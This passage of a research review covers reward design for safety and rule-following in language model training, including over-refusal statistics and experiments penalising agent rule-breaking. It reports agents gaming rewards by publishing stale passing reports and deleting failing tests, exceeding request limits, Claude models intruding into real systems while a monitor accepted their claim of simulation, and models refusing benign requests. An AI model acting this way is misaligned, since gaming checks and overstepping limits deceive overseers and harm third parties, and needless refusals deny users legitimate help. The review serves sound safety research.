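| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6% → 6.4% | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
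| Llama3.2-3B | 14.0% → 2.4% | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% → 0.3% | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% |

Attacks became much less successful on all three models. The two smaller models also refused fewer harmless questions, but the largest refused more. Zhang and colleagues report that general abilities held steady or improved, but the Llama model's score on a mathematics test fell by 8.3 points.

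### Priority between each pair of answers

A gate restricts answers that fail the main objective, but among those that pass, a secondary score can still reverse the order. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, prevent this for every pair of answers in a group. They start from a method that standardises each score within the group, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then adds the scores up. CONCUR first replaces the secondary scores *z* with

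$$\hat z = \arg\min_v \lVert v - z\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i \ge v_j \ \text{ whenever } \ p_i > p_j,$$

where *p* is the main score. These are the closest scores that never favour an answer with a lower main score. To find them, the algorithm averages neighbouring scores that are out of order.

Leng and colleagues did not test a safety reward, but their rule would apply to one as follows. Safety is the main score, and an answer with a safety score below 0.5 fails, so its helpfulness cannot count for more than its safety:

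| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Product | Standardised sum | Sum with CONCUR's order rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Borderline | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0.9, counted as 0 | 0 | −2.09 | −2.09 |

The product and the ordinary sum both favour the borderline answer. The standardised helpfulness scores of the first two answers are 0.07 and 0.96, the reverse of the required order. CONCUR therefore replaces both scores with their average, 0.52, so that safety determines which of the two answers ranks higher.

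The default version of CONCUR also gives equal secondary scores to all answers with the highest possible main score. This would be a poor choice when the main score measures safety, because an excellent reply and a curt refusal would score the same if both were fully safe, and training would not reward the more helpful one. An adaptive version relaxes this rule only if the secondary score tends to agree with the main one, and never when the main score is simply yes or no. A designer who ranks safety first would do better to use the order rule alone.

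Leng and colleagues tested CONCUR on mathematics, programming, following instructions and writing, using secondary scores that mostly rewarded short answers. Across three models, both versions of CONCUR averaged 4.4 to 5.7 points more than the standard method. The order rule alone raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points. However, Leng and colleagues note that the rule controls how answers in a group are ranked, not how the model's average main score changes after an update.

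Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, did test a priority rule with safety as the main objective. Their method, PAPO, first measures how far an answer is above or below average on each objective. Call these amounts *A*<sub>s</sub> for safety and *A*<sub>h</sub> for helpfulness. If their signs agree, PAPO adds *A*<sub>s</sub> and α*A*<sub>h</sub>, where α is the weight on helpfulness. If they conflict, the answer's combined score is approximately

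$$A_s\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha |A_h|}{|A_s|}\right)\right],$$

which always has the same sign as *A*<sub>s</sub>. With *A*<sub>s</sub> = 0.5, *A*<sub>h</sub> = −1 and α = 1, an ordinary sum gives −0.5 and discourages a safer-than-average answer, while PAPO gives 0.02. In tests on two models that take images as input, PAPO improved safety and kept helpfulness high. Its priority is weaker than CONCUR's, because helpfulness can still reverse the order of two answers that are both safer than average. For example, an answer with *A*<sub>s</sub> = 0.3 and *A*<sub>h</sub> = 1 scores 1.3, while one with *A*<sub>s</sub> = 1 and *A*<sub>h</sub> = 0 scores 1.

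### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, declining a request that the model could safely answer, is the counterpart of a robot that stands still. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a 1% chance of being judged harmful, while a polite refusal has a helpfulness of 0.2 and no risk. With a penalty *p* for harm, refusing earns more reward when 0.9 − 0.01*p* is below 0.2, or when *p* exceeds 70. A penalty of 100 would therefore make the model refuse a question that it could answer safely 99% of the time. If the helpfulness and safety rewards were multiplied, as in OpenAI's method, it would refuse only if the risk exceeded 78%. Multiplying lowers the reward for a risky answer by less than this penalty does, which makes over-refusal less likely but also tolerates more risk.

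In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), training with only a safety judge's estimated probability as the reward reduced successful attacks, but all 15 saved versions of a Llama model became less helpful than the original. Adding a helpfulness reward on benign and general prompts restored most of the lost helpfulness. The Llama model then won 59% and 53% of helpfulness comparisons with the original in two runs, but a Qwen model was still less helpful than its original.

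Over-refusal rates in current models vary widely with the questions. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models refused 0.4–2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, and 15.2–45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts. Models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.44% for GPT-4o and 0.06% for GPT-5.4 across nine languages.

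In biology, however, *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign research requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, although these figures come from only 12 prompts asked five times each. One change in framing also raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate across all prompts, benign or not, from 0.6% to 86.7%.

High refusal rates can come from a filter outside the model as well as from the model's reward. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of prompts that models tend to refuse needlessly, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The classifier, which works like a shield, thus caused nearly three quarters of the failures to answer, and a better reward for the model would not fix those.

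### Errors in the safety score

All these methods depend on the model or rule that judges safety. Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round of training and 85.9% in the third. Pandit and colleagues argue that this model reacts to words like "dangerous" instead of meaning, and found that it scored advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. They asked human experts to check a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. The older cost model had marked 94 of these answers as safe, and the new one had marked 786. The experts confirmed 714 of those 786, so the older model had flagged at least 620 safe answers as harmful.

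The older model's training may be part of the problem. It learned from safety labels, but also from comparisons that taught it to give the more harmful answer in each pair a higher cost, even when both were harmless. Five answers to one prompt have five safety labels but form ten pairs, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Pandit and colleagues trained their model only on safe and unsafe labels.

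A judge that mistakes harmful answers for safe ones can teach a model to cause harm. When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by a safety score of 0 or 1, harmful answers with a helpfulness of 0.9 earn 0.9*m* on average if the judge misses a fraction *m* of them. That is more than a refusal worth 0.2 once *m* exceeds 22%. A judge with a much lower overall error rate can still miss most harmful answers written in a particular style, and training would then encourage such answers. The high-confidence test of Chittepu and colleagues does not protect against this, because it uses the same cost model as the training.

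A designer also has to choose between a graded safety score and a yes-or-no verdict. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, turning the judge's probability into a verdict made training less effective. One likely reason is that a verdict doesn't show which of two unsafe answers is closer to being safe. But if a graded safety score is multiplied by the helpfulness reward, a gain in helpfulness can make up for a loss in safety. CONCUR's order rule could use the graded score without allowing that trade, but a difference of 0.01 between two uncertain scores would then be decisive.

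## Penalising rule-breaking by language model agents

A language model agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a phone line. Developers often reward such agents only for the outcome, because they can easily check a test suite or an account record to see whether the agent finished the job. This reward ignores the steps that led to the result, whereas a judge scoring a single answer can read all of it.

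Suppose an agent phones companies and customers to settle billing disputes and earns a reward of 1 for each dispute it settles. In one run it follows every rule, and in another it calls a customer who has asked not to be contacted. If it settles the dispute in both runs, it earns 1 each time, so training does not favour the first run over the second. If the forbidden call raises the chance of a settlement from 60% to 80%, training favours the violation, which earns 0.8 on average instead of 0.6. Stating the rule in the agent's instructions does not change these numbers.

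### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks to study this conflict. In each one, the agent can reach the goal without breaking a rule, but some run that breaks a rule earns more than any run that complies. If *V<sub>c</sub>* is the highest reward for a compliant run and *V<sub>s</sub>* the highest for a run with a violation, then

$$V_c < V_s .$$

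Shen confirmed both properties by carrying out example runs with the same tools that the agent uses.

In the API task, the agent completes computing jobs on its own machine or by sending requests to an outside service, and its reward measures the work done. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service keeps answering after the agent passes the limit. In the validation task, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report. The reward comes from the report, so the agent can raise its score by publishing an old passing report for software that is still broken.

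The agents were versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Their instructions stated the rules throughout training and testing, so ignorance cannot explain the violations.

### A single penalty for the whole run

Shen trained some agents on the task reward alone and others on

$$R_{\text{task}} - \lambda I, \qquad \lambda = 1,$$

where *I* is 1 if the run contains any violation and 0 otherwise. Later repairs do not cancel a violation. The best compliant run then earns more than the best run with a violation if λ exceeds *V<sub>s</sub>* − *V<sub>c</sub>*. This is the usual penalty threshold, the gain divided by the added risk, for a violation that the checker always records.

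In one validation run, an agent published an outdated report and earned the full reward of 1.000, although it had completed only 21% of the repair. No compliant run could have earned more than 0.947, so the penalty must exceed 0.053 on this task. A penalty of 1 reduces the agent's reward to zero.

The table shows the results on the API task, from 48 runs per agent and level of permission. A "profitable" violation is one in a run that earns more than any compliant run could. The work scores leave the penalty out:

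| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, tight limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation, tight limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished without a violation, tight limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, generous limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone made the agent better at its job but much more likely to break the limit. A developer who looked only at the work scores would have seen steady progress. The penalty removed the violations that increased the task reward, and the agent still made use of a generous limit. In one pair of runs, it sent 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the generous one, which raised its work score from 0.708 to 1.000. The penalised agent did slightly less permitted work than the agent trained without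 a penalty, so the penalty also caused a little unnecessary caution.

In the validation task, training on the reported score had the opposite effect on capability, lowering real repair from 0.926 to 0.208 even when the agent had full permission. Under the stricter rules, this agent broke a rule in all 48 runs, while an agent trained with the penalty broke none and scored 0.808 for real repair.

Mixing in tasks where breaking a rule brings no advantage slowed the spread of violations but did not stop it. After equal amounts of training, the profitable violation rate on the API task was 81.3% when every training task contained a conflict and 18.8% when a quarter did. The 18.8% rate rose to 97.9% when training continued to a total of 128 updates.

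A late penalty also worked less well than an early one. Shen continued training an agent that had already learned to break rules. The agent broke the API limit in 44 of 48 runs after further training with the task reward alone, and in 34 of 48 after further training with the penalty. An agent trained with the penalty from the start broke the limit in 4 of 48. This comparison is rough because the training lengths may differ, but it suggests that training the task first can leave habits that a later penalty only partly removes.

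These results come from one trained agent per condition. Shen's confidence intervals cover variation between test cases, but not between training runs. The difference between 75.0% and 8.3% is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain.

### Does the restraint carry over?

Shen also tested whether the agents' training carried over to other limits and kinds of task. The API agents received new jobs with different limits and differently worded rules. When the limits were tight, the agent trained with the penalty committed a profitable violation in 1 of 288 runs, compared with 135 for the agent trained without it and 10 for the original model.

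A second test replaced the overall limit with a separate limit for each account, a kind of rule that had not appeared in training. The penalty-trained agent broke the new rule in 16% of runs, the task-trained agent in 81% and the original model in 34%.

In a harder test, the agents had to release a finished product while the rules for approval changed. For example, the owner might revise a validation rule after the agent had already obtained a passing report, so that the report no longer counted. The agents had trained only on resource limits. The table shows how often they finished without a violation:

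| Release task | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence rules change | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| Same rules, warehouse setting | 77% | 52% | 88% |
| Same rules, public services setting | 27% | 33% | 46% |
| Evidence rules and vendor permissions both change | 42% | 45% | 56% |

In the first and last of these tasks, all three agents did all of the real work, so an outcome reward based on that work would have been the same for all three. The penalty helped in each setting, but the agent still broke a rule in almost half of its runs when the two kinds of change occurred together.

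Transfer was weakest between tasks with less in common. Agents trained on the validation task then had to allocate a limited budget over several periods. On new cases, the penalty-trained agent broke the limit in 39 of 62 runs, the same as the original model, while the task-trained agent broke it in 46. The penalty-trained agent committed slightly fewer profitable violations than the original model, 17 against 20. Here the penalty mainly prevented the increase in violations that came with task-only training, and did little to reduce them below the original model's level.

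### Penalties on individual steps

Under Shen's penalty, an agent that has already broken one rule is not penalised further for breaking another. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) instead penalises each bad step and keeps the reward for the outcome. A fixed program checks every action against the state just before it. The method penalises the words that produced a violation, such as calling someone before completing a required check, and gives a small credit for completing the check.

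Step penalties also help when the training algorithm favours runs that score above their group's average. If all four runs in a group fail, each scores 0 and the agent learns nothing. If one of them also deletes a database and loses 1 point for it, the average falls to −0.25. That run is 0.75 below the average and the other three are 0.25 above it, so the agent learns to avoid the deletion even though no run completes the task. The penalty has the same effect when all four runs succeed but one breaks a rule.

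For a score *O* + βΦ, where *O* is the outcome and Φ the score for the steps, the variance within a group is

$$\text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

When every run has the same outcome, only the middle term is left. Li and Shi argue that penalties supply this variation more reliably than rewards for progress, because an untrained agent makes many detectable mistakes but may never make partial progress on a hard task. For instance, a 30-billion-parameter model passed no hidden tests in 156 attempts to repair software, so it would have learned nothing from a reward for the share of tests passed.

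Agents trained on outcomes alone broke rules in nearly every episode of simulated administration and customer service tasks. The full method also scored individual steps, began with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, and phased out the step scores once the agent followed the rules. It brought violations close to zero and kept the success rate high.

The most realistic test used TerminalBench, in which agents type real commands into isolated computer systems. Averaged over five training runs of Qwen3-4B, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agents had not become passive. But they completed few tasks either way, 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. The test therefore shows that penalties can reduce harm by agents that usually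 fail. Li and Shi acknowledge that they have yet to show the same effect in agents that usually succeed.

### Where step penalties fail

Penalties without an outcome reward can teach a model to do nothing, just as a delivery robot can learn to avoid collisions by standing still. Li and Shi trained a model to write computer-checked proofs and penalised only the steps that produced errors. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, because the model could avoid errors by attempting nothing. Adding a credit for progress raised the success rate in one run, but the other two stayed at zero.

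A badly chosen rule can cause the same collapse even when the agent is also rewarded for the outcome. On an airline customer service test, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop taking risky actions altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this, but on average the agent did no better than one trained on the outcome alone. A program can check whether a change to a booking is allowed, but not whether it is the change the customer wants.

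A penalty or credit also cannot teach a step that the agent never tries. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file, and a write without permission failed without any warning. The agent never read the access file, even though its instructions included the rule, so it never earned the credit for doing so. Every method that used only rewards ended with no successes. After one demonstration of the correct steps, the agent learned to solve the task every time.

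Credits can also increase activity without producing results. In a software repair experiment with two training runs, an agent that earned credit for running tests ended up running them about 8 times per episode in one run and 13 in the other, but it fixed none of the bugs. It also repeated failed commands less often, although the credits did not directly reward this.

Li and Shi tried replacing the fixed program with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken a rule. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it flagged were false. In three training runs, agents trained with this judge averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never succeeded, while those trained with the fixed program averaged 0.38 and succeeded 33% of the time. Li and Shi call the fixed program decisive in every run, but the spread in success rates is what one perfect run and two complete failures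 would produce, so the comparison is weak evidence for either method.

### Rewarding attention to stated constraints

Instead of penalising violations, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, reward a model for letting the constraints in a request influence its plan. They compare the model's probabilities for a plan under the full request *x* with its probabilities under a version *x*′ that leaves out the constraints:

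$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x')\big].$$

Here *y* is the plan, and the KL divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The task reward is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user who wants a travel plan refuses to drive. The model chooses the train with a probability of 90% when its input includes this constraint and 50% when it doesn't, and otherwise chooses the car. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. With the weight α of 0.001 that Qi and colleagues used, this adds 0.00037 to the reward.

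A model that reacted to the same constraint by choosing the car 90% of the time would also have a divergence of 0.37. The extra term therefore rewards sensitivity to a constraint, whether the model obeys it or does the opposite. Only the task reward pushes the model towards obeying. The task reward can do this if a checker can tell valid plans from invalid ones, as it can for budgets and transport preferences in the TravelPlanner benchmark. These constraints help determine whether the plan succeeds, whereas making the forbidden phone call leaves the outcome unchanged or improves it, so CARL addresses a different problem.

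On TravelPlanner, Qwen3-8B initially satisfied every requirement in 2.2% of its plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 45.0% (81 of 180 test requests), and CARL raised it to 56.1% (101 of 180). On a block-stacking task, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 73.8% and CARL reached 77.2%. Qi and colleagues report one score per method and don't show how much scores varied between training runs, so the smaller gain on block stacking is less certain.

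The weight α can also be too high. In the block-stacking task, values from 0.001 to 0.005 gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, but 0.01 gave far lower accuracy. The divergence has no maximum, so a model can keep raising this part of its reward by moving its plans further from those it would make without the constraints. Qi and colleagues limit this with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

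Transfer to new tasks was weak. Models trained on TravelPlanner satisfied every requirement in 1.1% of plans on TripCraft, a harder travel benchmark, compared with 0.2% after ordinary training. Models trained on block stacking completed 21.1% of household tasks in a simulated home, compared with 21.9% for the original model and 18.8% after ordinary training.

### Mandatory rules outside the reward

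Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, argue against treating mandatory rules as terms in the reward. One reason is "constraint drift", in which a rule weakens as agents summarise their work, delegate tasks and call tools. For example, a rule against deleting files outside one folder may become "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary that another agent reads. Optimisation can also cause drift. If breaking a rule only lowers the reward, an agent may delete a failing test because the reported success raises the reward by more than the penalty reduces it.

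They propose to store each mandatory rule as a signed record, and to check critical actions against these records before carrying them out, as a shield does. Training then looks for the most useful run among those that kept every rule in force:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{permitted}} U(\tau).$$

*U* is the usefulness of a run τ. A run is permitted only if it uses up-to-date rules, stays within each agent's authority, keeps private information in allowed channels and leaves a record that others can audit.

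When a checker is perfect and the penalty is above its threshold, the penalty and the permitted set lead to the same choice of run. If the task reward changes, the penalty may need to change too, but the permitted set stays the same. In the validation example, the outdated report earned 0.053 more than the best compliant run could have earned. Multiplying the task reward by 20 would increase this advantage to 1.06, and a penalty of 1 would no longer be enough.

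However, the training signal that Li and colleagues suggest brings a penalty back in. Leaving out a small constant, each run in a group receives

$$A = \begin{cases} (U-\mu)/\sigma & \text{if permitted},\\ -\lambda \sum_j \max(0,\; \epsilon_j - m_j) & \text{otherwise}, \end{cases}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of usefulness among the permitted runs, *m<sub>j</sub>* is the run's score on requirement *j*, and ε<sub>*j*</sub> is the minimum.

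Suppose two permitted software patches have usefulness scores of 0.6 and 0.8, so they receive −1 and +1. A third run scores 0.95 because it deleted a failing test, but it misses one requirement by 0.5. Its usefulness is therefore ignored, and with a penalty weight of λ = 1 it receives −0.5. Training would then discourage the weaker permitted patch more strongly than the run that broke the rule. To prevent this, λ must be above 2 in this group, and a smaller shortfall would need a larger λ. Placing every violating run below the worst permitted one, as CONCUR's order rule does for pairs of answers, would make it unnecessary to choose λ.

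If every run in a group breaks a rule, the signal contains only penalties, as in the proof-writing experiment where the model stopped attempting proofs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that excluding such runs can hamper exploration. They also accept that some instructions, such as "be careful with this data", cannot be turned into precise checks, and they leave those to written policy or human review.

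They tested filters, without training any agents, by replaying 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks among cooperating agents. Without protection, private data leaked internally, to another agent or the shared memory, in 68.8% of runs. Filtering the final answer reduced leaks in the answer from 27.2% to 2.9% but left internal leaks unchanged. Checking every message and memory entry reduced internal leaks to 4.6%.

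Li and colleagues then searched for the most useful filter that kept forbidden exposure below 2%. The best one kept all the permitted information in the final answers, while the strictest one removed all of it. This shows that an exposure limit and a measure of usefulness can be applied separately to recorded runs, but not how agents would behave if they could adapt to the filter.

### Violations that no checker records

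Both penalties and permitted sets depend on someone or something noticing the violation. Suppose a checker misses a fraction *m* of runs with a violation and wrongly accuses a fraction *f* of compliant runs. The expected penalties are then (1 − *m*)λ and *f*λ, so the compliant run is better only if

$$\lambda > \frac{V_s - V_c}{1 - m - f}.$$

If a violation gains the agent 0.3 in task reward and the checker makes no mistakes, the penalty must exceed 0.3 to discourage it. If the checker misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant runs, the penalty must exceed 0.4. If it always misses one kind of violation, no penalty can discourage that kind, and training will reinforce it whenever it increases the task reward.

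Shen, like Li and Shi, mostly avoids this problem by building tasks in which a program encodes the rules and records every relevant action. The same kind of check sets the penalty in training and counts violations in the test, so a low violation rate shows only that the agent avoids violations the program can detect. Li and Shi wrote most of their rules by hand and describe discovering such rules automatically as an open problem.

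Benchmark scores can miss rule-breaking. On an outside benchmark, one of Shen's agents, trained only on the task reward for resource limits, had to build a model that predicted numbers from data. The agent left the answers in the model's input, which the instructions prohibited, and the benchmark recorded almost no error. Shen found the violation by inspecting the code and hiding the answers, which made the predictions fail. The original language model had removed the answers in the matching run. Shen did not estimate how common such cases were.

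Detecting cheating in a real agent's records is harder still, because nobody has listed every forbidden action in advance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search for cheating in the tests behind its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

### Current agents

Some of the strongest current models still take actions that their developers consider unacceptable. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and no prompt listed which systems were off limits. Anthropic identifies recklessness and a bias towards reading real systems as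 simulated. It found no single root cause. The biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's claim that the systems were simulated. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a wider range of models and measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. These models differ in much more than their rewards, so the rates cannot show which way of training against violations works best.
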